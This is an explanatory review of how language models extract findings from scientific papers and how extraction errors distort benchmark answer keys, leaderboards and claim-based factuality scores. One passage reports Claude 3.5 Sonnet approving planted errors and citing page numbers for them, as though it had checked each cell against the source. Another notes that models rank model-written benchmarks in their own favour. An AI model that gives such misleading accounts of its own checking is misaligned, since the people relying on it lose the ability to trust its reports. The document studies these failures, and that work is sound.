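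The reviewer should ask for whole sentences. If a record gives 50% as the rereading group's two-week score and quotes only "51% and 50%", a text search will find the quote in the paper, and the mistake is hard to see. The full sentence begins "Twelve weeks after the lecture", which shows that the 50% comes from the twelve-week test. A page number is weaker evidence than either kind of quote, because a program has no text to match and a person still has to find the passage.

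### Reading the paper again

Asking a model to review its own record does little. When Li and colleagues gave the model its first answer together with the paper, recall rose by less than two points. Oami and colleagues also found only modest changes in background data when they asked models to review their answers or reason step by step.

Ren and colleagues report a much larger improvement from a more elaborate procedure. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the report of a cancer-drug trial and its supplement, and asked for survival and response figures for all patients and for subgroups defined by a protein on their tumours. The correct table had 12 rows. In a single attempt, the model made at least one error in each of eight rows and omitted two. In one subgroup, it swapped the median survival times of the two treatment groups. Inside Ren and colleagues' system, the same model extracted the whole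 table correctly.

That system first searches the publications for treatments, subgroups and outcomes, and uses them to set up an empty table. The model then fills the table, rereads the source and corrects its entries over several rounds. For each cell, it receives only the passages, tables and figures that seem relevant.

The empty table works like a list of wanted outcomes, which alone could explain why no rows went missing. Rereading and shorter inputs could explain the corrected values. Ren and colleagues did not test these parts separately, and the comparison covers only one trial, which they chose to illustrate how a single attempt fails. Full recovery of that one table is a poor guide to the system's usual accuracy. In their larger test on 30 cancer trials, three other models working together got 690 of 804 entries (86%) exactly right.

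A reviewer can also run the same extraction several times and combine the results. Sharma ran an extraction three times on 69 papers. The runs found 435, 440 and 439 settings with acceptable quotations, and together they found 475, 8% more than the best single run. This helps only if the runs differ. Sharma's runs differed because the graphics card was too small to hold the whole model. On a larger card, three runs gave identical output.

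Jacobson and colleagues' assistant lists the types of fact it has not yet found and searches the paper again for those, up to a fixed number of attempts. This should fill some empty fields, but it would not recover the twelve-week result if the outcome field already contained the two-week scores.

### Using a second model

A second model can either check an existing record or make its own. Stewart-Evans and colleagues found checking unreliable. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the ten planning documents and a human reviewer's extraction from them, and asked it to look for mistakes. It suggested 38 additional passages on the policies, of which the researchers judged eight potentially useful. It also proposed four passages that did not come from the document in question.

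The researchers then planted errors in the extraction and repeated the request. Claude caught 2 of the 39 errors. It confirmed nine of ten wrong publication dates and all seven wrong descriptions of a policy's type. It also accepted all the swapped rows and columns and cited page numbers for them. Claude noticed one of four unrelated sentences the researchers had inserted, and it named pages where two of the others supposedly appeared.

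The test was hard for a model from 2024 because each request covered five documents and many fields. A current model that checks one field against one passage would probably do much better, just as GPT-5 found contradictions far more often when it saw only the relevant text. But the page numbers made the approval look as if Claude had compared each cell with its source, when it evidently had not, and any checker could mislead in the same way.

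The alternative is to have two models extract the data independently and compare their answers. Gong and colleagues report that this reduced hallucinations from about 2.5% to 0.25% where the models agreed, citing *Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews* (Khan and colleagues, 2025). Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus to extract 23 items from each of 22 publications on prostate-cancer trials. They developed the instructions on five of the publications and tested them on the other 17.

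GPT-4-turbo and Claude agreed on 342 of the 391 test answers (87%), and 94% of those were right. On the other 49, GPT-4-turbo was right 41% of the time and Claude 50%. Agreement therefore separated reliable answers from doubtful ones, but it did not make either model hallucinate less. The lower hallucination rate applies only to the agreed answers, and the hallucinations were concentrated in the 49 that someone still had to resolve.

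Agreement was much less informative about omissions. The agreed answers had a precision of 1.00 but a recall of 0.92, so nearly all of the roughly 20 wrong ones omitted something that the paper contained. GPT-4-turbo's overall recall was 0.87 and Claude's was 0.91, so if they had missed values independently, both would have missed about 1.2% of them (0.13 × 0.09). The agreed answers lacked about 8% of the expected values. The comparison is rough, because the figures are averages over papers, but it suggests that the same values were hard for both models.

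Requiring two models to agree works better against fabrications than against omissions, because two models rarely invent the same number. If both miss a number, they return the same blank, so they still agree.

The pattern persists in newer models. In the orthopaedic study, *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Gemini 3 Pro was fully correct in only 11 of the 56 fields that GPT-5.2 got wrong or left incomplete. The researchers counted 342 fields as agreements, but about 27 of these had incomplete answers, which a reviewer who trusted every agreement would have accepted.

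Merging three models' records also gave Li and colleagues no more recall than the best single model, Grok 3. The merged record had 14.3 points more recall than GPT-4o-mini's but 0.3 points less than Grok 3's, so the average gain of 5.9 points came mostly from the low recall of GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model.

The rule for merging may explain part of this. Li and colleagues had Gemini combine the three records without seeing the papers. It kept a value if two models agreed on it, and otherwise preferred the one with the highest stated confidence. Suppose only one of three models reports the twelve-week result and only one, perhaps a different one, invents the sentence about graders. A majority vote would remove both, while keeping everything any model found would preserve both. Sharma's rule, which keeps any finding with a quotation that the program can locate, would preserve the twelve-week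 result and remove the invention. Pooling the models' findings and then applying Sharma's rule is the most promising measure discussed so far against both errors, although it can't recover a finding that every run missed.

### Sending disagreements to a person

Asking two models to resolve their disagreements takes no human time, but agreement reached this way is weaker evidence than initial agreement. Khan and colleagues showed each model the other's answer for the 49 disputed items and asked for a critique. The models then agreed on 25, but only 76% of those answers were right, compared with 94% of those they had agreed on initially. The reviewer should therefore separately mark answers agreed on after discussion, or check them herself.

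Sending all 49 to a person would have meant checking 13% of the answers, and each model was wrong on about half of those. That is a good use of a reviewer's time, but it would not catch findings that both models omitted.

A person can use confidence scores to find doubtful fields even when there is only one record. Ren and colleagues derive the scores from repeated rounds of extraction. An entry is labelled "high" if every round gives the same number, or every round gives "not reported", and the source clearly refers to the right group of patients. Less consistent entries are labelled "medium" or "low". The labels divided the 804 entries from the 30 cancer trials as follows.

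| Label | Entries | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 741 | 670 | 90.4% |
| Medium | 29 | 12 | 41% |
| Low | 34 | 8 | 24% |

A person who checked the 63 entries labeled "medium" or "low" would find 43 errors. Blanking those entries would remove the same errors but also lose 20 correct values, so checking them is better if someone has the time. The other 71 errors, more than 60% of the total, were labeled "high".

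Ren and colleagues therefore also flag entries that come from poor-quality figures or from trials with several published versions. These conditions accounted for 50 of the 71 errors. If a person corrected those 50 errors and all the medium and low entries, 783 of the 804 (97%) would be right. Ren and colleagues do not report how many correct entries the additional flags would send for review, so the amount of work is unclear.

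Repeating an extraction should expose guesses better than it exposes consistent misreadings. Gong and colleagues reported that ChatGPT-4o's answers were reproducible 94.1% of the time when the paper stated the information and 77.2% when it did not. A number that changes from run to run may well be fabricated. But if a model overlooks the same figure in every round, its answer of "not reported" gets a "high" label.

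A model can also score each field against the source. In *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, Goh and Mueller (2026) present such a method from their company, Cleanlab. It sends the document and the finished record to a checking model five times with different instructions. Depending on the instructions, the model scores the whole record, scores every field, or lists suspicious fields. When the model returns a list, the method assigns 0.1 to each listed field and 0.9 to the others. It then averages the scores for each field.

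Scoring each field separately is useful because a mostly correct record can still contain a wrong field. In Goh and Mueller's test on personal data, GPT-5 got 97.9% of the fields right, but only 46% of the documents had no errors. A warning about the whole record would apply to more than half of the documents without showing the reviewer which fields to check. Goh and Mueller also found that a checker missed errors when it judged a whole record but caught them when it had to score every field.

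In one example, an invoice is dated 12 February for $1,530.00, but the extracted record gives 31 February and $1,530.50. The method gives these two fields scores of 0.03 and 0.16, and gives the correct vendor and currency 0.99 and 0.98. Across four datasets and five models, it was better at ranking wrong fields below right ones than asking a checking model for scores directly. The company tested its own product, and used financial news, personal data, insurance claims and data tables, so the result may not apply to scientific papers.

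The invoice errors are distortions, which a checker can spot by comparing two values. Goh and Mueller also instruct the checker to lower the score for missing information but do not report how often it catches omissions. For the quiz paper, the checker would have to notice that an outcome field with two correct scores is missing two others. When Fox and colleagues tested model judges on omissions of this kind in clinical notes, most judge designs did little better than chance. A high score on a field is therefore better evidence that its content is right than that it is complete.

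## When extracted findings are a benchmark's answer key

Errors that survive these measures pass into whatever someone builds from the records. One common product is a benchmark's answer key, the set of answers it treats as correct. If a model extracted the key, a tested system loses points for reporting a finding the extractor left out and for not reporting one the extractor invented.

### A key written by GPT-4

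MASSW, the dataset that supplied the five fields for the quiz paper, has an answer key made of extracted findings. Zhang and colleagues collected 191,055 papers from 17 computer-science conferences and kept the 152,027 that had both a title and an abstract. They asked GPT-4 to fill in the five fields for each paper. A safety filter blocked 12 papers, which left 152,015 records.

Their instruction, like the one for the quiz paper, told GPT-4 to write "N/A" where the abstract had nothing on a field. It also included a worked example based on the abstract that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. That abstract reports translation scores of 28.4 for English to German and 41.8 for English to French, but the sample answer swaps them. GPT-4 was therefore given a distorted finding as a correct answer every time it filled in a record. It probably picked up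 the format from the example more than the mistake, but nobody seems to have checked even this record against its abstract.

The finished records became the targets of five prediction tasks. In each task, a model receives the earlier fields and predicts the next one: key idea, method, outcome, projected impact or the paper's title. Except in the title task, the score measures how closely the model's text resembles what GPT-4 wrote in that field.

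The test set has 60 papers from each conference, 1,020 in all, and includes only papers for which GPT-4 had filled all five fields. About 41% of the records (62,506) met that condition. Some papers can qualify only because GPT-4 invented something. For example, the abstract of a well-known paper on residual networks, a way of training very deep image-recognition systems, describes the method, the results and several competition wins, but does not discuss the future. GPT-4 still wrote that the paper "paves the way for more elaborated deep learning models". A correct "N/A" would have made the paper ineligible for the test set. If it were selected, a model's proposals for future work would be compared with a forecast that the researchers never made.

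Some mismatches between an answer key and an abstract may not be extraction errors. GPT-4's record for the Transformer paper gives translation scores of 27.5 and 41.1, which differ from those in the abstract printed beside it. These scores probably come from another version of the abstract, so anyone auditing a key needs the exact text that the extractor read.

### What the check on 126 papers covered

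To validate the records, Zhang and colleagues had two people independently fill in the same fields for each of 126 papers. They then measured how similar GPT-4's text was to the human text. On one measure, where 1 means identical in meaning, the similarity between versions of the outcome averaged 0.936 for two people and 0.931 for GPT-4 and a person. They concluded that the dataset was highly accurate.

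This comparison can't show whether GPT-4 left fields empty, because it includes only abstracts in which both the person and GPT-4 found the field. If GPT-4 wrote "N/A" where a person had found an outcome, the average excluded that abstract.

The measure is also insensitive to missing details within a field. Zhang and colleagues give scores for several rewordings of one outcome. A version that replaced "100x fewer parameters" with "far fewer parameters" scored 0.933, about the same as two people's descriptions of the same paper. A record could therefore lose a number without scoring noticeably below the human level. An unrelated sentence about effective communication still scored 0.759.

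They checked for fabrications separately, using the abstracts in which people had found nothing for a field. The article gives only percentages, so the counts below are the smallest whole numbers that fit the percentages for all three models tested. The 95% intervals are based on those counts. The last column estimates how many of GPT-4's filled fields should have been empty, assuming that GPT-4 filled the field wherever people did.

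| Field | Abstracts where people found nothing | GPT-4 answered "N/A" | 95% interval | Filled fields that should be empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 24 | 14 (58%) | 37–78% | 10 of 112 (9%) |
| Method | 19 | 8 (42%) | 20–67% | 11 of 118 (9%) |
| Outcome | 11 | 7 (64%) | 31–89% | 4 of 119 (3%) |
| Projected impact | 52 | 48 (92%) | 81–98% | 4 of 78 (5%) |

The result for outcomes rests on 11 abstracts, so GPT-4's true accuracy there could be anywhere from a third to nine in ten. GPT-4 recognised a missing projected impact far more reliably than a missing outcome, but the last column shows that a larger share of its projected impacts should have been empty. This is because many more abstracts lack a projected impact than lack an outcome.

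Some of these entries may be misplaced rather than invented. GPT-4 might have described a new algorithm under "method", when that field asks how the researchers tested it. GPT-4 was still the best choice available. GPT-3.5 never left the context field blank when the context was missing, and Mixtral, an open model, did so in about one in 24 abstracts.

The sample may also be a poor guide to the full dataset. GPT-4 correctly left the context blank in about 11% of the sampled abstracts (14 of 126), but only 1.4% of the finished records have no context. If a fifth of all abstracts lack a context, as in the sample, GPT-4 supplied one for most of them, and about 18% of the contexts in the key should be empty. If not, the sample happened to contain unusually many abstracts without a context.

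GPT-4 appears to have omitted some projected impacts. It left the field blank in 52% of all records, whereas people found no projected impact in 41% of the sampled abstracts. If the sample is representative, at least one record in ten lacks a projected impact that a person would have found.

### How a flawed key changes a score

MASSW scores a prediction by how closely it resembles the record, so the effect of a single error is hard to trace. That effect is easier to trace in a benchmark that counts findings one by one.

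Suppose a paper has N findings and the extractor omits a share o of them. The answer key then contains N(1 − o) true findings. If fabricated findings make up a share f of the finished key, the true findings are the remaining 1 − f, so the key has N(1 − o)/(1 − f) entries.

A tested system has a true precision p and a true recall r. It reports rN of the findings, in a list of rN/p statements. If the key's errors have nothing to do with what the system finds, the key contains a share 1 − o of the system's correct findings, and the system doesn't repeat any of the inventions. It therefore gets rN(1 − o) matches, which gives

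measured precision = rN(1 − o) ÷ (rN/p) = p(1 − o)

measured recall = rN(1 − o) ÷ [N(1 − o)/(1 − f)] = r(1 − f)

When the key omits a finding, a system that correctly reports it appears to have fabricated it, which lowers the system's precision. When the key includes an invented finding, leaving it out counts as a miss and lowers the system's recall. The same errors have the reverse effect on the extractor's own scores, where omissions lower recall and inventions lower precision.

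The quiz paper can serve as an example, with its ten statements as the findings. Say the extractor dropped the twelve-week result and the standard deviation and added that the graders did not know the groups. The key has nine entries, eight of them true, so o = 2/10 and f = 1/9. A perfect system reports all ten findings and matches eight:

precision = 8/10 = 80%, recall = 8/9 = 89%

A system that reports only the eight findings in the key has the same recall as the system that reported everything in the paper, but its precision is 100%, so this benchmark would rank it higher.

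A distorted entry in the answer key lowers both precision and recall. If the key gives 50% instead of 62% for the rereading group, a system that correctly reports 62% is marked wrong for that answer and also marked as missing the key's entry. If one of the key's ten entries is distorted this way, a system that extracts all ten findings correctly scores 90% on both measures.

Newer extractors should distort benchmark scores less. If Claude Fable 5's output in Shakya and colleagues' mineral study were used as an answer key, and all its extra sets of values were wrong, a perfect system would score about 89% precision and 90% recall. Those scores are still low enough to matter when the best systems are a point or two apart.

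Someone who has estimated o and f with a two-way audit can correct for them by dividing measured precision by 1 − o and measured recall by 1 − f. In the quiz example, both corrected scores are 100%. The correction is valid only if the key's errors are unrelated to what the tested systems find.

### When the errors favour one system

Suppose two systems each extract six of the quiz paper's ten findings and invent nothing. Both have a true precision of 100% and a true recall of 60%. System A's six findings are all in the key. Four of System B's are in the key, but the other two, the twelve-week result and the standard deviation, are not.

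| | True value for both | System A, measured | System B, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 6/6 = 100% | 6/6 = 100% | 4/6 = 67% |
| Recall | 6/10 = 60% | 6/9 = 67% | 4/9 = 44% |

System A's recall is higher than it should be because the key is shorter than the paper's list of findings. System B's precision falls by a third because it reports two things that a reviewer would especially want to know.

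On a single paper, this can happen by chance. If the extractor had dropped two of the ten findings at random, both dropped findings would be among a given system's six a third of the time, and neither would be about 13% of the time. Over many papers these differences average out, and both systems approach a precision of 80%.

Omissions in the answer key create a lasting gap between systems' scores only if the extractor tends to miss what one system tends to find. This is plausible because different models tend to miss the same values, as the two in Khan and colleagues' study apparently did. If the extractor overlooked figures and appendices, a system that also overlooks them will score well, while one that reads them will appear to fabricate findings. Newer, better models could therefore score too low against a key extracted by an older model.

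Correcting for o does not solve this. Dividing the two measured precisions by 0.8 gives System A 125% and System B 83%, when both should have 100%. The impossible 125% is at least a sign that the errors and the systems are related.

### Models that share the extractor's inventions

The formulas also assume that a tested system never repeats an invention from the key. Suppose a system reports all ten findings and adds the key's invented claim that the graders did not know the groups. Nine of its 11 statements match the key, so its precision is 82% and its recall is 100%. The perfect system scored 80% and 89%, so repeating the fabrication raises both scores.

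This can happen only if two models make up the same thing. They seldom invent the same number, but they might well add the same stock detail, such as a common precaution in trials. On multiple-choice tests, at least, models do tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions with three wrong options, so two models guessing at random would pick the same one a third of the time when both were wrong. Models agreed substantially more often than that, and two related Llama models did so 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

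Voting is therefore a weak way to correct an answer key. In the Colombian test, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. But a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, and every model may choose the same one. An extractor can invent almost anything, so the rates of shared error on multiple-choice questions probably overstate how often two models would add the same invented sentence to a record.

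Benchmarks that models write from scratch are a closer comparison. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) report in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* that such benchmarks favour the model that wrote them, strongly enough for each model to rank itself first. They worked mainly with machine translation and found a bias both when the model wrote the test material and when it scored the answers. *Silencer* (2025) measured the same kind of bias across seven models, but some did worse than expected on model-written benchmarks. An extractor has less freedom than a model that makes up its own questions, because the source paper determines most of what the extractor writes.

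MASSW allows a rough check, since GPT-4 wrote the answer key and a later version of GPT-4 was one of the three models tested. The table shows the models' scores for predicting outcomes without examples. BLEURT is a trained measure of similarity in meaning, and ROUGE-1 counts shared words.

| Model | BLEURT | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.420 | 0.126 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.406 | 0.228 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.340 | 0.206 |

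GPT-4 shared the fewest words with the key, but it should have shared the most if it had benefited from phrasing things as the key does. With two examples in the prompt, the three models were almost level on that measure (0.283 to 0.288). GPT-4's small lead in BLEURT could reflect better predictions, or a resemblance to the key because a related model wrote it. Distinguishing these explanations would require a key written by people or by an unrelated model.

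A more direct test is to see which models agree with benchmark labels known to be wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, did this with 114 models and seven benchmarks, some of which test how well a model picks the better of several responses. Most of the reward models, which developers train to score responses, showed no special tendency to agree with the wrong labels. But one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of them, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers tuned it too closely to them, but the model's answers aren't enough to tell which.

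The same test would work for an extracted answer key. The benchmark's makers could audit a sample of papers, list the fabricated findings in the key, and count how often each system repeats them. None of these studies did this with a key extracted from papers, so fabrications shared by the key and the systems are a plausible problem of unknown size.

### FIRE-Bench: a key made from captions

Some benchmarks have answer keys that stay closer to the researchers' own words. In *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent receives the research question from a published machine-learning paper but not its methods or results. The agent must design and run its own experiments and draw a conclusion. The answer key is the caption of one of the paper's main figures or tables, together with the prose that describes it. GPT-5.2 splits both this text and the agent's conclusion into single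 claims and decides which ones match. On the 30 core tasks, the best agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, had an average F1 of 46.7%.

A key taken from a caption is less likely to contain invented findings than one taken from a model's summary, but it can still lose findings when GPT-5.2 splits the text. Wang and colleagues compared the automatic splitting of agents' conclusions with a person's and found a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.86. They didn't test the keys this way, but if the error rates are the same there, the omission rate o is 0.14, the fabrication rate f is 0.05, and a perfect agent would get an F1 of about 90%. If splitting the agent's conclusion independently introduced errors at the same rates, its F1 would be about 82%. Errors of this size can't explain a top score of 46.7%.

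However, the comparison was somewhat lenient. One agent had studied how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant passage sits in a long input. It reported that accuracy was best near the beginning and worst in the middle, with a mild rebound at the end. The automatic version kept the first two claims but replaced the rebound with advice to put important material first. The evaluators counted all three claims as matched, but on a strict count, precision and recall would both be 2/3. The rebound matters because the published finding is that accuracy is highest at the start or the end. In another example from the same task, the benchmark's error analysis lists an agent's failure to notice the rebound as a mistake.

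An answer key can also contain findings that don't address the task's question. In one task, agents had to determine whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs and longer hospital stays for certain racial groups. The "ground truth" printed in an error example for this task instead concerns recommendations for expensive procedures and differences in how the model perceived patients. If that text was used for scoring, an agent that answered the question could hardly match it. Two of the four agents scored zero, and none scored above 34.2%. Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores to the agents' failure to remove racial cues from the patients' notes before adding race labels. But according to a report printed elsewhere in the paper, one agent did remove those cues, and it found no significant differences. Some of the lost points may therefore be due to the key.

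Wang and colleagues considered whether agents lose credit for valid findings. They classified the claims that matched nothing in the answer key as contradictory, unrelated, overgeneralised or alternative. Only 4.5% to 10.9% of the claims were alternative, meaning plausible conclusions that the original results do not support. But the scheme has no category for findings that the paper reports and the key lacks, so it can't show how much the keys omit.

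The checks on extraction can be small. For FIRE-Bench, people rated GPT-5 Pro's outlines of five papers, and the average ratings were 4.8 to 5.0 out of 5. In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) extracted a research goal and an idea from each of about 100,000 computer-science papers. They chose the extraction prompt by having people and a model compare seven versions on 15 papers. They used some of the extracted ideas to train a model that proposes ideas, and others as references against which a judge compared its proposals. A consistent extraction error would therefore appear in both the training data and the test.

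### Leaderboards assembled from papers

A leaderboard ranks methods by the results that papers report on the same dataset. Volunteers have compiled many leaderboards by hand, often incompletely. In *Efficient Performance Tracking*, Şahinuç, Tran and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could do this work. They built 27 leaderboards by hand from 43 papers on language processing and asked GPT-4 Turbo and three open models to reconstruct them. The results are now dated, but they show how an extraction error can affect a ranking.

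GPT-4 Turbo did best. When it had a list of the tasks, datasets and metrics to look for, it identified them with a recall of 86% to 91%. Its recall for results was 68%. It recovered 55% of complete leaderboard entries, which need the correct task, dataset, metric and result.

Şahinuç and colleagues compared each extracted ranking with the correct one. They calculated the share of papers the two rankings had in common in the top one, top two, top three and so on, then averaged those shares. If the correct order is A, B, C and the extracted order is B, A, C, the shares are 0%, 100% and 100%, which average 67%. GPT-4 Turbo's leaderboards averaged 54%, lower than the score in this example.

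Şahinuç and colleagues examined 58 errors from the five papers where GPT-4 Turbo extracted results least accurately.

| Cause | Errors |
|---|---|
| Confusion with values in other tables, such as taking a development score for a test score | 19 (33%) |
| Confusion with material in the appendix | 18 (31%) |
| Result missed altogether | 21 (36%) |

Omissions outnumber wrong values in most extraction studies, but here nearly two-thirds of the errors involved confusion with other material. These errors came from the papers on which the model did worst, so the proportions may not hold for the rest. A wrong value can do more harm to a leaderboard than a missing one. Leaving out a paper doesn't change the order of the others, but a score that is too high moves a paper ahead of ones that beat it. Inflated scores also collect at the top of the leaderboard, where readers look.

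### Errors in keys that people wrote or checked

An answer key can contain errors even when people extract the findings instead of a model. Goh and Mueller wanted to test their error detector on public benchmarks for structured output, in which a model fills fixed fields from a document. They found that many of the models' apparent errors were mistakes in the answer key. Every benchmark they reviewed had a substantial number of wrong or inconsistent answers in its key.

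In a benchmark on personal data, the answer key labels the date of an examination as a person's date of birth and an unexplained number in a login message as a credit card number. The key for a set of leases gives 31 December 2014 as the end of a five-year term that starts on 1 January 2009. The key copied this mistake from the contract, but the official registration certificate in the same file has the correct year, 2013. The benchmark would mark a system wrong for giving the correct year.

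Other answers are inconsistent. A financial benchmark labels "assets" as a financial entity in one sentence but not in another with the same meaning. A system that treats the two sentences alike will be marked wrong on one of them, even if its rule is correct.

Goh and Mueller sell a tool for finding errors and published their own replacement benchmarks, so they had reason to emphasise the problem. They give examples but no overall error rate. Still, anyone can check the examples against the documents, and several of the answer-key entries they cite are plainly wrong.

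Errors in an answer key also spread when one benchmark borrows from another. Land and Bikel traced some wrong answers to older datasets, including GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Later benchmarks had copied the answers, sometimes into many variants of the same question. Errors in an extracted key can spread the same way if other researchers reuse the records without checking them against the papers.

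### When a ranking survives

Benchmark users often care more about which system is better than about exact scores. If the key's errors affect all systems equally, they multiply every precision by 1 − o and every recall by 1 − f. This narrows the gaps between systems but does not change their order by precision alone or recall alone.

*BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark about how a program's running time and memory use grow with its input, includes a simulation of errors in the answer key. The researchers replaced correct labels with wrong ones and recalculated the scores. Every model's score moved by nearly the same proportion. This supports the algebra, but it doesn't show that real errors behave this way, because the simulated errors were unrelated to any model's weaknesses.

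An F1 ranking can change even when the errors in the answer key are unrelated to the systems, because omissions and inventions reduce precision and recall by different factors. The next table applies the error rates from the quiz key (o = 2/10, f = 1/9) to a cautious system that reports few findings and a thorough one that reports many.

| | True precision | True recall | True F1 | Measured F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
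| Cautious system | 90% | 50% | 64.3% | 55.0% |
| Thorough system | 53% | 85% | 65.3% | 54.3% |

The thorough system is slightly better, but it ranks second when scored against the extracted key. This key has more omissions than fabrications, so it reduces measured precision more than recall, which lowers F1 more when precision is the lower score. Since extractors usually omit more findings than they fabricate, extracted keys will tend to favour cautious systems. Publishing precision and recall separately would avoid this particular reversal.

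If an answer key omits a larger share of one system's correct findings than another's, it can reverse their ranking. Suppose one system has a true precision of 60% and another 55%. If the key lacks 20% of the first system's correct findings but only 10% of the second's, their measured precisions are 48% and 49.5%, so the second system appears more precise.

Land and Bikel cite work showing that the answer key for MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, contained enough errors to change rankings. *SALUS* (2026) examined BIRD, a benchmark for turning plain questions into database queries, which ranks systems on a public development set and a hidden test set. For the top 30 systems, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.664, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Systems with nearly equal scores kept their order across the two sets more often than would be expected if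 the label errors were random. One explanation is that both sets contain the same kinds of error, so a system that happens to fit them gains on both. The researchers also mention other explanations, including a fault in their estimate of the noise, and advise caution about small differences between the top systems.

If one model extracted every record in an answer key, getting the same ranking from two halves of the papers proves little about the key, because both halves are prone to the same kinds of extraction error. A second key, extracted by an unrelated model or written by people for a sample of the papers, would be a better test.

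Wrong entries in an answer key can be found without reopening every paper. Land and Bikel flagged 874 questions on which stronger models matched the key less often than weaker ones did. By combining the assessments of several strong models, GPT-5.4 classified 81% of these questions as having a wrong answer or no single right one, compared with 3% of the rest. The method could expose a fabricated finding in an extracted key, unless the stronger models give the same fabricated answer.

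It can't expose an omission, because a dropped finding has no entry in the key on which to compare models. Dropped findings turn up among the systems' answers that match nothing in the key. The benchmark's makers should therefore sample those answers, starting with the ones that several systems gave, and check each against the paper. If the paper supports an answer, they can add it to the key and rescore every system. System B would then get credit for the twelve-week result.

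## When extracted claims are what gets scored

Extraction is part of the test in claim-by-claim scoring, whereas in a benchmark with an extracted answer key it happens beforehand. A model, the extractor, splits a system's text into single claims. A second step checks each claim against a source, and the score is the share of claims the source supports. The extractor can omit, distort or fabricate claims here too, but these errors now misrepresent the system's own text, so the system can gain or lose points because of mistakes it didn't make.

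Min and colleagues popularized scoring a text by its extracted claims in 2023 with FActScore. As Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) describe in *VeriScore*, FActScore breaks a text such as a generated biography into "atomic" facts, each holding one piece of information, and checks them against a source such as Wikipedia. SAFE, a 2024 successor, uses Google Search. VeriScore also uses Google Search, but it extracts only claims that can be checked and skips opinions, advice and fiction.

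### Ten claims, two of them false

Suppose a chatbot summarises the quiz paper in ten claims, eight of them right. The two wrong claims are that the rereading group scored 50% after two weeks and that the graders did not know which group each participant was in. The true score is 80%.

The extractor can change the score even when the summary stays the same. If it drops the sentence about graders, the score becomes 8/9, or 89%. If it keeps all ten claims and adds an unsupported one, the score is 8/11, or 73%. For example, it might infer "one quiz every two days" from "five quizzes over ten days", although the paper never gives the spacing.

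Nothing in the first result shows that a claim is missing. The dropped claim has left both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so 8/9 is also the correct score for a nine-claim summary with one error. More generally, suppose the extractor keeps a share *t* of the true claims and a share *u* of the false ones, and adds *a* unsupported claims. The score is then

8*t* / (8*t* + 2*u* + *a*)

If an extractor loses true and false claims at the same rate (*t* = *u*) and adds nothing, its score stays at 80% even when it loses half of all claims. Omissions change the score only when those rates differ, but every unsupported addition lowers it.

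The checking step can't restore a claim that was dropped during extraction, a limit that *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes for fact-checking systems in general. The score also doesn't measure what the chatbot itself left out, so a summary with only one correct sentence and nothing else can score 100%.

### Adding a recall term

SAFE and VeriScore add a form of recall to discourage very short answers. If *S* is the number of supported claims and *C* the number extracted, precision is *S*/*C* and recall is *S*/*K*, capped at 1. Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims extracted from all the tested models' responses in the same domain. The final score is the F1 of precision and recall, which simplifies to 2*S*/(*C* + *K*) when *S* is at most *K*. The table assumes that *K* is 10.

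| What the extractor does | Share supported | With the recall term |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts all ten claims | 8/10 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Drops a false claim | 8/9 = 89% | 16/19 = 84% |
| Drops a true claim | 7/9 = 78% | 14/19 = 74% |
| Adds an unsupported claim | 8/11 = 73% | 16/21 = 76% |

The recall term increases the penalty when the extractor drops a true claim, but dropping a false one still raises the summary's score. *K* is also only a count, so a chatbot could replace the twelve-week result with a trivial true claim without changing its recall.

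*Beyond Precision* (2026) instead measures recall against a list of reference facts, and can weight the facts by importance. If the twelve-week result is on the list, omitting it lowers the score. Omitting a false claim still doesn't lower the score, because false claims aren't on a list of facts. To detect that error, someone has to list the claims in the text, true or not, and compare the extractor's output with the list. *EAVer* (2026) reports an F1 score of this kind for extraction, separately from its verdicts on truth.

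Scores without a recall term are still in use. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) applies four claim-based measures to summaries, each a share or an average over the extracted claims. One of them excludes claims judged irrelevant. If the sentence about graders were judged irrelevant, the quiz summary would score 8/9 even with perfect extraction.

### What hand checks find

Extractors rarely invent claims. In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to extract and check claims in a single pass. The first author examined 401 of its claims from 21 responses. None was invented, but about six of the responses (29%) had claims missing. With so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from 14% to 50%.

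Two-thirds of the incomplete responses were missing three claims or fewer. But in half of them, the model extracted claims only from the last few sentences, so any error near the beginning would have gone unchecked.

The verdicts were less reliable than the wording of the claims. About 8.5% were wrong, and 76% of those passed a claim that the evidence did not support. Together, these errors would raise the measured share of supported claims by about four percentage points.

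Rajendhran and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the combined task, with three worked examples. It found no checkable claims in about 29% of cases (matching the other 29% figure by coincidence). Without extracted claims, evaluators can't calculate a share for the response. They can exclude it, which hides the extraction failure, or score it as zero, which penalizes the system that wrote it.

Other hand checks found fewer omissions. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that 409 of 410 extracted claims were faithful to the 15 responses they came from, and that extraction missed three claims. *VetScore* (2026), which scores answers to veterinary questions, found problems in 11 of 120 text segments. None was an invented claim, but five slightly changed the meaning. The effect on the combined score was small.

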